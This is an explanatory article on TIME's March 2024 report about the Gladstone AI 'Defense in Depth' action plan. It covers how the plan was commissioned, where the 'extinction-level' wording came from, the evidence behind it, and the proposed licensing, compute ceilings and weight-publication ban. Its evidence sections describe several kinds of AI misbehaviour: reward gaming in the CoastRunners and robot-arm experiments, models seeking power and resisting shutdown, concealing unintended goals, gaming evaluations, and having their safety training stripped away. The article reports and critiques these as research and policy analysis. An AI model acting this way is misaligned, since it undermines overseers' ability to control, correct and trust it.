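# TIME's March 2024 exclusive on the Gladstone AI report and its "extinction-level" warning

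## What did TIME report, and how did the study come to be commissioned?

*Defense in Depth* is a policy report on the dangers of advanced AI that Gladstone AI, a four-person company, wrote for the US State Department and delivered on 26 February 2024. The action plan, as Gladstone calls it, proposes requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to get a government licence, capping by law the computing power anyone may use to build such systems, and creating a federal agency to run the scheme. The public learned of the report from TIME magazine two weeks after Gladstone delivered it.

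TIME correspondent Billy Perrigo broke the story on 11 March 2024 in *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. TIME had obtained the report before its release that day. Perrigo opened with the report's central message, that the government must move "quickly and decisively" against the risks AI poses to national security, which at worst could cause an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

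*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) defines a frontier lab as an organisation that builds cutting-edge, general-purpose AI and whose research aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI) or could plausibly lead to it. Its examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It defines AGI as a system that can outperform humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains, for instance by producing long-term plans that would probably work in the real world. TIME uses a weaker definition, a technology that could do most tasks at or above human level. The difference matters because the worst scenarios in *Defense in Depth* require a system that can out-plan the people trying to stop it, and a system that does most tasks about as well as a person might not be able to do that.

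Labs train these systems by having computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model's outputs are good enough. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so a thief who copies them has the complete model, and a lab that publishes them cannot take them back.

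Perrigo reports two dangers described in the plan. Weaponization risk is the risk that people use advanced AI for catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Loss of control is the risk that a system outmanoeuvres its developers, and the plan attributes it to failures of alignment, the unsolved problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The plan argues that a commercial race makes both risks worse, because the first company to reach AGI stands to collect most of the profit. Every lab therefore has an immediate reason to build bigger systems and a much weaker reason to spend on safety. TIME calls the proposed remedies "sweeping and unprecedented". Besides the licences and the cap, they include possible jail terms for publishing the weights of powerful models, tighter controls on AI chips, and public money for alignment research.

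### From a start-up to the State Department

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, two of the plan's three authors, founded an AI company in 2016. It went through the start-up incubator Y Combinator when Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, was running the incubator. In VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, the brothers said that their doubts began with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and turned serious a year later with its successor, GPT-3. GPT-3 was much larger and much better, which suggested to them that developers could get more capable systems largely by making them bigger. Jeremie Harris said the model gave them a "slope" and a "y-intercept", meaning how fast ability rises with size and how far the field had already come. They checked the idea with researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, left their company, and spent the next year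 on safety research and on briefing defence and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain.

The American briefings began in 2021. The brothers told TIME that many of the officials they met early on agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. Late that year they found an office that was responsible, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Its teams have a mandate across agencies to address risks from emerging technologies, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Jeremie Harris briefed the Bureau with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was then Gladstone's chief executive and became the plan's third author. The Bureau invited bids for a study in October 2022.

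HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022), a notice in a database of federal awards, appears to be that invitation. The Bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund posted it on 26 October 2022 and offered a single award of up to $250,000, open to American companies, universities and non-profits. The Fund wanted an assessment of the "proliferation and security risks associated with advanced AI", and it asked bidders to cover accidental as well as deliberate harm, "including misalignment". Loss of control was therefore in the brief from the start, a month before the release of ChatGPT made such worries common, though the Bureau wrote the brief after hearing from Gladstone.

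The sources disagree about when the work was commissioned. TIME, citing public records, describes a federal contract from November 2022. A passage quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, apparently Gladstone's own description, puts the commission in October. Neither month fits the notice well as an award date, since bidding closed on 28 November. A company record, HigherGov's *Gladstone Ai Usa*, lists the firm's latest federal award under 11 January 2023 but doesn't name the award. The authors say they developed the plan over thirteen months, which, counting back from delivery, gives a start in late January 2023. The most likely sequence is an invitation in October, a deadline in November and an award in January.

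In those thirteen months the authors spoke with more than two hundred people from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud computing companies, AI safety organisations and the frontier labs. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that they had looked for sceptics of AI risk as well as worried researchers. They also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction looked for weak points in the draft analysis and recommendations. Before the plan, the authors had produced "Deliverable 2", a 2023 survey of AI technologies with a section on risks. The plan cites this survey in its bibliography and bases its opening claim about catastrophic risk partly on it.

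According to TIME, the study could inform a decision on whether to add AI to the list of risks that the Bureau monitors. TIME asked the State Department what it had decided and got no answer.

Whatever the formal decision was, later funding indicates that these officials now treat AI as a proliferation problem. In spring 2024 the same fund offered $2 million under the State Department's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* to help AI developers guard against theft and leaks, with a trial at a company outside the United States. The stated reason was that AI could spread technical information about weapons of mass destruction. In 2026 the fund, by then part of a renamed bureau, offered another $4 million under the State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*. It is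 harder to say whether Gladstone persuaded them, because the department had also asked its outside advisory board to study AI and arms control in the same month as the invitation to bid. Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) reported the board's conclusion that AI would probably make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop.

### What "commissioned" means

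The State Department paid for the study, chose its subject and received the result, but did not adopt it. The plan's first page describes the document as "produced for review by the United States Department of State", makes the authors responsible for the contents, and adds that their views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or of the government. TIME quotes this disclaimer in its fifth paragraph. The department ignored several requests from TIME for comment on the report, but an official spoke to CNN that week. Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that the official confirmed the department had commissioned the study and stressed that the report does not represent the views of the US government.

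The form of the award supports the same conclusion. TIME calls it a contract, but the notice offered a cooperative agreement, which American law treats as a kind of assistance, closer to a grant than to a purchase. The amount, $250,000, is also small for a government that wants to settle a question of this size. This doesn't make the study worse, but "government-commissioned" means only that the government paid for it, not that any official came to believe the warning.

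Gladstone also had a commercial interest in the subject. It earns its money by briefing government employees on the technical side of AI, and TIME notes in parentheses that parts of the plan recommend heavy government spending on that kind of education. The company has kept working for the government. Federal Compass' *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence* records an Air Force contract from June 2025 with a ceiling of $5 million. Such interests are common among consultants, and the brothers had given up an AI company to work on the problem, which suggests that they were concerned about it before they built a business around it.

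### Where the phrase "extinction-level" comes from

Most readers could see only the plan's thirteen-page executive summary, which does not contain the phrase "extinction-level". Extinction comes up in the first footnote, where Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risks as risks of events "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". They do not estimate the likelihood of extinction there, and they later write that the "timescale and degree of risk are highly uncertain".

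The stronger wording comes from the full document, which readers had to request from Gladstone. TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), written after a review of the whole text, quotes the warning that AI could "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species", and Egan quotes the same words. TIME quotes the phrase without "pose" and uses its own verb, "cause", so the other two outlets cannot simply have copied their longer quotation from TIME.

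The outlets attach different conditions to them, though. TIME and CNN say the threat arises in the worst case, while TheStreet says it arises if AI remains unregulated. The first condition describes the most extreme of a range of outcomes, and the second is closer to a forecast of what will happen if Congress does nothing.

TIME's headline omits the qualifiers "could" and "in the worst case", both of which appear in Perrigo's opening sentence. It refers to a threat that the United States must avert, and a shorter headline on the same page reads "AI Poses Extinction-Level Risk, State-Funded Report Says". Someone who saw only the shorter headline would think that a study funded by the State Department had found a risk of extinction, but Gladstone AI had written that there could be one, and the department had said nothing on the matter.

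Sources give different lengths for the full document. TIME reported that the version delivered to the State Department was 247 pages long. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), a long review by a blogger who follows AI closely, counts 284 pages, or 161 without the acknowledgements and references. Gladstone may have lengthened or reformatted the text between delivery and release, but nobody has explained the difference.

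### The exclusive as journalism

Perrigo's article is more careful than its headline on many points. He gives the price of the study and the size of the company, states that AGI does not yet exist, and reports the authors' doubts about some of their proposals. He also describes the plan's suggested limit on training as an example, which the authors intended but several other readers missed. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review, evidently one of the authors, credits TIME with getting this right.

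The article has less on the risk itself. It relies on the plan, the Harris brothers and one outside expert, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen was responding to TIME's summary of one recommendation, the ban on training above a set limit, and he discussed whether Washington would adopt it and how far American law could reach. TIME also cites polling by the AI Policy Institute, in which more than 80% of the American public believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and 77% of voters wanted the government to do more to regulate it. Such polls are good evidence on the politics of regulation, but they cannot show whether the public's worry is justified.

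Nobody quoted in the article disputes that AI could threaten human survival, though skeptics were not hard to find. The plan itself, as Mowshowitz notes, names two prominent researchers, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who put the risk very low. A news story about a document has to report the document first, and an advance copy leaves little time to survey the field. Still, a reader could come away thinking that the debate was only about how to respond to the danger, when many researchers were still debating whether it existed.

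The article ends with a fair account of the brothers' defence of their plan. They present themselves as friends of the industry, and Jeremie Harris tells TIME that they love the Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things". In his view, the motto stops applying once the possible damage is large enough, and he thinks the default course leads to systems that people can weaponize catastrophically or cannot control. To people who care mainly about the benefits of AI, he says that one of the worst cases is that "you get a catastrophic event that completely shuts down AI research for everybody", and the benefits never arrive. On this argument, a developer who wants cures for diseases should accept some limits now, because one disaster could bring a far harsher ban.

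This argument is sensible, and it requires only an accident bad enough to turn the public and Congress against the technology, not extinction. That makes it easier to believe than the headline, but it also supports less. Fear of a political backlash could justify inspections and better security without justifying a ban on training larger models, which would itself delay the benefits Harris wants to protect.

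## What evidence did the report give for an extinction-level threat?

The action plan contains little of the argument for its own warning. TheStreet complained that the plan mentions evidence for loss of control without exploring it. Harris, Harris and Beall had already given the full argument in *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (2023), which they submitted to the State Department almost four months before the plan.

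### AI as a weapon

Larger models had consistently been more capable than smaller ones, and the training compute of the leading models was growing about fourfold a year. The survey inferred from this that abilities useful in an attack would grow too, and named three: carrying out catastrophic malware attacks, helping to design biological weapons, and directing swarms of autonomous agents. It described AI systems as "very likely" to show at least some of these abilities within three years.

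The report also argues that such abilities would spread easily, because altering a large model is far cheaper than training one. Labs train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this safety training can be removed once anyone can download the model's weights. The report cites experiments in which researchers did this to open-weight models. In one case, a small amount of further training undid the safety training by accident, using less than a dollar's worth of computing.

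This part of the argument rests on published research and a trend that anyone can check. It was still a forecast in 2024, when, as VentureBeat noted, no AI system could fully carry out such attacks. It also predicted mass casualties rather than extinction. A crashed power grid would not end the species, and a disease could do so only if someone made it, released it and defeated every attempt to contain it. The report's term "WMD-like" fits this evidence much better than "extinction-level".

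### Why a capable system might resist being switched off

The report's case for an extinction-level threat depends mainly on loss of control, and it begins with the difficulty of giving an AI system the right goal. Developers train a system to score well on some measure, but the measure never quite matches what they want. OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for points in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. It circled in the wrong direction, smashing into walls and other objects to collect points, and never ran the race properly. In another experiment, human judges scored a simulated robot arm on grabbing a ball. The model learned to place its hand between the ball and the viewer so that it only appeared to grab the ball.

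Even a perfect measure might not be enough, because a system can learn to pursue something that merely coincided with it during training. Researchers trained a model to reach a coin in a video game but always put the coin in the same place, so they couldn't tell whether the model had learned to reach the coin or the place. When they moved the coin, the model ignored it and went to the old spot.

Suppose a company trains a system to balance an electricity grid over a whole year. If the operators switch it off in March, it can't balance the grid for the rest of the year, so a plan that keeps it running scores higher than an otherwise identical plan that doesn't. A system that is good enough at finding high-scoring plans will therefore tend to find ones that prevent shutdown. The same reasoning applies to gathering resources and to stopping people from changing its goal, and Harris and colleagues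 call all three behaviours power-seeking. The reasoning works for almost any goal and does not assume that the system is afraid or wants to live.

The last step assumes that the system can out-plan the people trying to stop it. According to the report, if such a system blocks its own shutdown and gathers resources without limit, it "will necessarily cause large-scale physical destruction" as a side effect.

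The support for these steps gets weaker as the argument goes on. Published experiments show systems learning the wrong goal, though in games where nobody could get hurt. The claim about shutdown rests mostly on theory, including a 2019 mathematical paper on power-seeking. The report adds that simple agents in simulated environments learned to seek positions with the most options, but its source is a forum post that Edouard Harris co-wrote. It cites nothing for the word "necessarily". The claims around that word rest on a blog post by Yoshua Bengio, a BBC News story about Geoffrey Hinton and a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bengio and Hinton helped to found modern AI and their opinions deserve weight, but they are still opinions, and the step from malfunction to catastrophe relies on them.

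*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which the survey cites, breaks a similar argument into six premises, making it easier to see how doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about 26%. That would be a terrible risk, but it wouldn't justify the word "necessarily".

The argument also may not cover every system. A system that answers one question and stops has little to gain from staying on. The survey seems to reflect this, since it ranks a system that runs continuously and keeps a memory as more dangerous than a chatbot that starts afresh each time.

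Gladstone acknowledges in the plan, as quoted by TheStreet, that "no direct empirical evidence" shows that a future AGI would be dangerous. It adds that none shows AGI would be safe, and that its method, theory guided by experiments on weaker systems, has "significant limitations". A lack of proof on both sides does not make the two outcomes equally likely. The AI testing organisation METR has since reached a similar view. *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), its submission to the White House, calls it plausible that AI systems will end up with unintended goals, conceal them and resist attempts to remove them, though this is also a judgement rather than a measurement.

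### What people inside the labs said

The claim that a race between AI labs makes everything worse rests partly on ordinary economics. The survey quotes a leaked Anthropic document for investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". A lab that believes this has a strong reason not to stop for a safety problem. The survey relies on interviews for evidence of whether labs actually cut corners.

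TIME covered these interviews in a separate article on the day of its exclusive, Perrigo's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (2024). One person described what the authors called a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that did not want to slow down. Another worried that their lab could not contain an AGI, even though it expected to build one soon. According to the plan, many technical staff privately judged that security at many frontier labs could not withstand a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. The authors thought attempts to steal models were likely to succeed, "if they have not already". Egan also reports that one person thought the open release of a particular next-generation model would be "horribly bad" because its powers of persuasion could "break democracy".

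The report names neither the speakers nor their labs. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that many of these people expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they spoke publicly. That is a good reason for anonymity, but it means readers can't tell whether the speakers came from one lab or several, or whether their managers had an answer to what they said. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME.

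Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the authors' worry and already mostly agreed with them, thought this evidence would not persuade an informed sceptic. In his review, he counted three accounts of poor preparation for loss of control, from about two hundred conversations. A sceptic could reasonably assume that these came from the three most worried people, each describing their biggest concern. Mowshowitz wanted figures, such as the percentage of people asked who thought their lab was unprepared.

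This objection is strong because a few quotations would look much the same whether three of the two hundred people were worried (1.5%) or sixty were (30%). Jeremie Harris also described the project to Perrigo as a "de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers" who doubted their organisations' course, which suggests that worried people were especially likely to take part.

For some claims, though, one good witness is enough. Mowshowitz discusses an account of a major lab testing newly enhanced autonomous agents with no monitoring and no controls. If that happened, it was reckless, however careful everyone else was. But nobody outside can check that account or the warning about theft. Mowshowitz pointed out that no stolen model had publicly turned up, which he found odd if security was really so poor.

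The report's best defence is the range of people its authors consulted. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that they spoke to the executive, policy, safety and capabilities teams at top labs, and to academics, AI auditors and civil society groups. The government weapons experts who challenged the draft could judge whether an AI-assisted attack was realistic. They had no special knowledge of whether an AI system would resist being switched off, so their review probably did more to support the argument about attacks than the one about loss of control.

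Lab employees have since spoken in much larger numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports a letter about the pace of AI development with 1,224 signatures from frontier labs. No such count was available in 2024, but the signatures measure support for the letter and cannot confirm what any lab was doing then.

### Tests that cannot prove safety

Labs can test their models before release, but Perrigo reports that the plan advises regulators not to rely heavily on these tests, known as evaluations. A developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, and teaching a model to hide dangerous behaviour is easier than removing that behaviour. The plan cites an expert with "direct knowledge" of one unnamed lab, who judged that the lab was gaming its evaluations in this way. The accusation is serious, but it rests on this one anonymous source.

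They argue more generally that, even if everyone is honest, evaluations "can only reveal the presence, but not confirm the absence, of dangerous capabilities". If a model fails when testers ask it to break into a computer, they know only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that much time. A better prompt or a few hundred dollars of extra training might bring out the ability later.

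Specialists widely accept this. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test as a lower bound on what a system can do, and adds that misalignment may be impossible to test for. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter, makes the same point about lower bounds, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes a growing consensus among experts that current tests fall short.

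The point is correct, but it is a reason for caution, not evidence of danger. No inspection can prove that an aircraft has no faults, yet regulators still certify aircraft after enough varied tests. According to the survey, GPT-4 showed a capacity for deception and for designing chemical attacks, which any reasonable evaluation should have flagged, and OpenAI released it anyway. But the release caused no catastrophe, so the warning signs may have meant less than they seemed to.

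### The 4% to 20% poll

The plan also includes estimates its authors gathered privately from people at frontier labs. The estimated chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 ranged from 4% to 20%. Egan notes that the authors call these estimates informal and probably biased.

TheStreet found a post on X in which one of the Harris brothers put the sample at "5-10" people and called the 20% figure "slightly more anomalous". He added that those working on the most advanced systems always gave higher numbers. They may have known more, but people who expect AI to become very powerful are also more likely to take such jobs. The respondents were contacts who chose to answer, so the range can't be treated as the opinion of the labs.

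The question also did not mention extinction. "Global and irreversible effects" could cover far smaller events, and Mowshowitz wondered whether an AI campaign that swung a presidential election would count. He noted that Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe starts at a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage. By that definition, he would have put the chance for 2024 near the low end of the range, but he called those numbers "crazy high" as estimates of existential risk.

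No such incident happened in 2024, but that barely counts against the forecasts. A 4% chance of disaster leaves a 96% chance of a quiet year, and even the 20% estimate leaves an 80% chance. Someone who began 2024 thinking the true risk was equally likely to be 20% or zero should, after a quiet year, lower their confidence in the 20% estimate from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1), or about 44%. For the 4% estimate, the same calculation gives 49%. Even three quiet years in a row would have had a 51% chance if the risk had stayed at 20% a year. This doesn't make the estimates right, since a single year can hardly confirm them either.

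### Hype and real threats

David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet in March 2024 that he saw "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". He took the national security risks seriously and agreed that labs needed better security. He thought AGI was a long way off, because models still produced made-up facts and biased output, and that there was "some time to think about it".

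Governments can check some of the claims about weapons themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A test in which a model completed a serious cyberattack would support the argument about weapons, but it would not establish a risk of extinction, because people can survive the loss of even an important computer network.

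Loss of control is harder to check, partly because people disagree about what it means. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that policymakers still lack a shared, usable definition. In the plan, Harris and colleagues describe a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". A model that ignored an instruction or escaped a test environment would fall far short of that description.

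According to the survey, no system of 2023 came close. In its account, people could still control AI at the time because its capabilities were limited, a reason that gets weaker as models become more capable.

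## How would the licences, compute limits and new agency have worked?

Gladstone's plan would roughly keep AI weak by law until researchers know how to control stronger systems, which is one response if people could control the AI of 2023 mainly because it was weak. Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that the government should first stabilise the situation and get better at safety and security. He said it would need a legal framework for labs to "scale up these systems safely and securely" only after that.

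Harris and colleagues divide their plan into five "lines of effort". In the first one to three years, the executive branch would impose interim safeguards on developers, tighten control of the chip supply and set up an AI Observatory to follow the field. Officials would use the time gained to train staff and write contingency plans, and the government would fund research on safety and alignment. From about the fourth year, Congress would replace the interim rules with permanent law. Diplomats would then try to write the same safeguards into international law and control the supply chain jointly with allies.

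The authors wanted interim measures because AI might advance too quickly for ordinary lawmaking, but the legal basis for these measures was doubtful. They listed four laws the president might use, including the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry, but conceded that these might not apply. Their fallback was to ask labs and cloud companies to comply voluntarily, which Mowshowitz doubted would work.

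### An agency that could refuse permission

The permanent law would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA) with the power to write rules and grant licences. According to TIME, frontier companies would need the agency's permission to train and deploy any model above a certain level of training compute. Training above a second, higher level would be illegal. Licence holders would have to follow RADA ("responsible AI development and adoption") safeguards, which govern how a developer trains, secures and releases a model.

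Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a large training run needs a lot of hardware, which is hard to hide. A legal limit might also reduce the pressure on labs to race, since each would know that its rivals had to stop at the same point.

FAISA could lower the ceiling if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities, and raise it once there was enough evidence that the best models were safe. Raising it would be hard to justify by the authors' own reasoning, because they say tests cannot confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability. FAISA would have to accept less than proof or leave the ceiling where it was. It also couldn't test the larger models that a higher ceiling would allow, because nobody could legally train them.

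The law would also let victims sue. Developers would have a duty of care to prevent accidental harm, stop their systems from breaking into other people's, and secure the model weights. Mowshowitz read this as partly strict liability, under which a developer pays for damage even if it wasn't careless. A developer could protect itself by volunteering for a stricter class of licence than its model required. He thought this option could be an alternative to very low compute limits, because each company would judge how dangerous its own model was and pay if it was wrong. But no company can pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it. Mowshowitz noted that the report doesn't mention compulsory insurance, a remedy he associates with the economist Robin Hanson.

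The Gladstone AI report proposed criminal penalties for the worst violations. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to make it a felony to ignore an order to stop, but he found the offence of breaching "the conditions" too vague. The proposed emergency powers would have let the government suspend a licence, make a company switch off particular abilities, or halt work across the industry. Companies could have sued for their losses if the order later proved unjustified. Mowshowitz was nervous about these powers, though he supported their substance. The US government has since used export controls for a similar purpose. In June 2026 it barred non-US nationals from two Anthropic models, then lifted the ban within three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

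FAISA would have broad discretion, and Mowshowitz complained that the plan leaves out the best arguments against giving it any. Governments often regulate badly. Interest groups rework a careful design until it no longer does what its designers wanted, and the result is hard to undo. Large companies that at first suffer under a licensing system may also learn to use it to their advantage, which economists call regulatory capture. Mowshowitz still preferred licensing to doing nothing. The authors wanted the law to avoid stifling innovation, particularly at small firms, but the flexibility that would let FAISA keep up with the technology would also give lobbyists more decisions to influence.

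### Where the limits would fall

The full document illustrates the scheme with four tiers of models. Mowshowitz reports the levels, each ten times the one before, and suggests higher ones:

| Tier | Example level | Treatment, as Mowshowitz reads it | Where he would start the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10²³ FLOP | Developer must check the model's score on a standard exam | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 | 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer must protect the weights and may not publish them | 10²⁵ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁶ |
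| 4 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Nobody may train the model | 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ |

A Tier 2 model that scored 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, would move up to Tier 3 regardless of its compute.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Mowshowitz uses an estimate of 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, which originally came from the research group Epoch. That is about twice the Tier 4 threshold. On these numbers, the law would have forbidden Google's Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, which was already on sale. The older GPT-3.5 would have fallen in Tier 3.

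This conflicts with TIME, which describes the example ceiling as "just above" the compute of GPT-4 and Gemini. Rounding could explain the mismatch. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* places GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at 10²⁵ FLOP, and someone using that round figure could describe a ceiling of 10²⁵ as GPT-4's level. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two accounts. The difference matters because labs could have kept building models like GPT-4 under the ceiling TIME describes, but not under the one Mowshowitz describes.

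Mowshowitz agreed with the plan's structure but objected to its compute limits. He pointed out that a ban starting below GPT-4 would either force companies to withdraw models people were already using or give those models a permanent monopoly. He also expected it to push AI development abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. According to the plan, the US would stay competitive because the rules would leave most American AI work alone and better security would stop foreign rivals from stealing American models. That argument is much more convincing if the limits are high. Ben Brooks, former head of public policy at Stability AI, also read the full plan and criticised its limits.

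A commenter on Mowshowitz's review, evidently Edouard Harris, replied that both critics had misread the numbers. The commenter said every threshold was an example of how a regulator could calculate consistent limits from the plan's principles, and that any actual recommendation might have been out of date within months. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said people will treat an example as a proposal anyway, so the authors should have picked numbers they would actually want.

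The text supports Harris, since even the executive summary says regulators should set their own thresholds, but the disclaimer covers only the numbers. If the report's principles, applied to the facts of early 2024, produced a ban on models like GPT-4, a regulator who followed them at the time could have imposed the same ban.

Even a higher ceiling would have broken with American policy, which at the time used compute thresholds to trigger reporting and other duties, not to make training illegal. Greg Allen, the outside expert in TIME's article, called a ban on large training runs "extremely unlikely" without an outside shock. Mowshowitz was less sure, reasoning that a year or two earlier Allen would probably have thought a reporting threshold very unlikely too.

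Other proposals set much higher compute limits. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023) puts the tier for "major harm" at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure* would stop training at 10²⁷ FLOP.

The industry soon passed the example ceiling by a wide margin. No publicly known model had used more than 5×10²⁵ FLOP by April 2024, according to the law firm Fenwick. Labs rarely publish the compute of their newest models, so any comparison with 2025 and 2026 is rough. If the fourfold yearly growth in Gladstone's survey had continued from that April level, the largest runs of late 2026 would need about 2×10²⁷ FLOP, two hundred times the example ceiling and twice the lowest one Mowshowitz thought realistic. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end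 of 2028. The European Union's AI Act uses the same 10²⁵ level, but only to impose extra duties. This growth shows how much a government would have had to forbid, but it doesn't prove that the ceiling was wrong, because the ceiling was meant to prevent it.

### Eighteen months of warning

The example levels were so low because the authors wanted to give governments more time to notice a dangerous project and respond. They measure this time with the AI breakout timeline, which is how long an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the current best. Arms controllers use a similar measure for how quickly a country could make the material for a nuclear bomb. Contingency planners would decide how much warning they need, and regulators would set the limits to match. In Harris and colleagues' example, training a model equal to GPT-4 takes 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

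A rough calculation, which is not the plan's own, converts that into a number of chips. Spreading 2.1×10²⁵ operations over 18 months requires about 4.4×10¹⁷ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and a well-run project might get 40% of that, so it would need about 1,100 chips. A government that wanted 18 months of warning would therefore have to stop any unsupervised group from getting more than about 1,100 H100s.

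Large companies already had far more chips. Meta used over 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. On the same assumptions, those chips could do GPT-4's training in about 38 days. A company could spend years obeying a limit on the size of training runs and still own enough chips to break it within weeks, so the scheme also needed a way to monitor how large owners used their chips.

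Better algorithms make the problem worse. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the compute, the 1,100 chips could do it in nine months instead of 18. To restore the delay, the government would have to cut the permitted number to about 560, and cut it again after every further improvement. If the trend goes far enough, the authors write in a passage quoted by TIME, it could "ultimately become impractical" to stop the spread of advanced AI by controlling compute.

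Later work supports the concern. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, find that rising efficiency lets more actors reach a given level of performance over time. It also lets those with the most compute reach new levels, so the leaders may stay ahead. A fixed ceiling would reduce that lead, because the leaders could no longer use their extra chips on a single larger model. The law firm Cravath (2026) warns that efficiency gains could make compute thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals. A ceiling might speed this up, since developers who cannot legally use more compute have a strong reason to use it more efficiently.

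In response, Gladstone suggested that FAISA could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient. It cited FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the central calculations in a language model, as an example of important work from outside the major labs. Gladstone acknowledged that such a rule could hurt the American AI industry and might prove unworkable. The rule would also mean censoring ordinary computer science, which people publish constantly and in many countries. Mowshowitz understood why Gladstone wanted it but thought it went too far. His objection was reasonable, but without such a rule the compute limits would protect less every year.

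### A ban on publishing weights

Under the plan, the authorities would "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the authors had spent a long time looking for alternatives to such a measure. The low cost of stripping out a model's safety training persuaded them. If a published model later proves dangerous, he said, "all you can do is just take the damage".

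He is right that release is irreversible, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report seeking a middle way between open and closed AI, makes the same point. But irreversibility only matters if the model can do serious harm. The example tiers would have prohibited publishing GPT-3.5, yet Mowshowitz doubted that publishing it would have been a big deal. Harris told VentureBeat that nobody yet knew how to measure how dangerous someone could make an open model, and that early controls would give researchers time to find out so that open releases could continue.

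In TIME, Allen sympathised with the worry but asked whether a ban would simply make open-source developers move to Europe. The US Commerce Department's NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications, raised the same difficulty, noting that the risks would persist if other capable countries did not restrict weights too. It added that some commenters thought the First Amendment might protect publishing weights as speech. In July 2024 the White House decided that restrictions were unnecessary for the time being, as Fortune (2024) reported.

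Allen's point is close to decisive against a ban by one country when the danger is international, such as an AI-assisted pandemic. It is weaker if only a few companies, most of them American, can afford to train the best models, because a national ban would then still delay everyone else.

Brooks (2025), in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source*, argues that locking the best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create a "new form of digital feudalism". Mowshowitz worried that if dangerous models spread widely, governments would have to police every device able to run or retrain one, which would intrude on people's freedom far more than controlling a few large data centres. Both fears are reasonable, and which matters more depends mostly on how dangerous open models become.

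### Chips, allies and China

The authors thought that controlling the spread of AI chips might be the most important part of the plan. TIME reports that they wanted the government to explore granting export licences only for chips with built-in technology that could show whether a buyer was using them in a large training run. Inspectors could use this to enforce the compute ceiling abroad. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that such chips could also help countries check each other's compliance with a treaty.

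The authors envision a treaty under which cloud companies everywhere would report large users of computing power and an International AI Agency would monitor compliance. They concede that reliable verification is unsolved. They also don't propose more intrusive monitoring, because buyers who dislike American controls may pay someone else to build chips without them. Each new control makes a foreign chip industry more attractive, and a successful foreign industry would end America's influence over the supply. David Bader, a computer scientist who praised much of the plan, told TheStreet that this would probably be "one of the hardest regulations to create".

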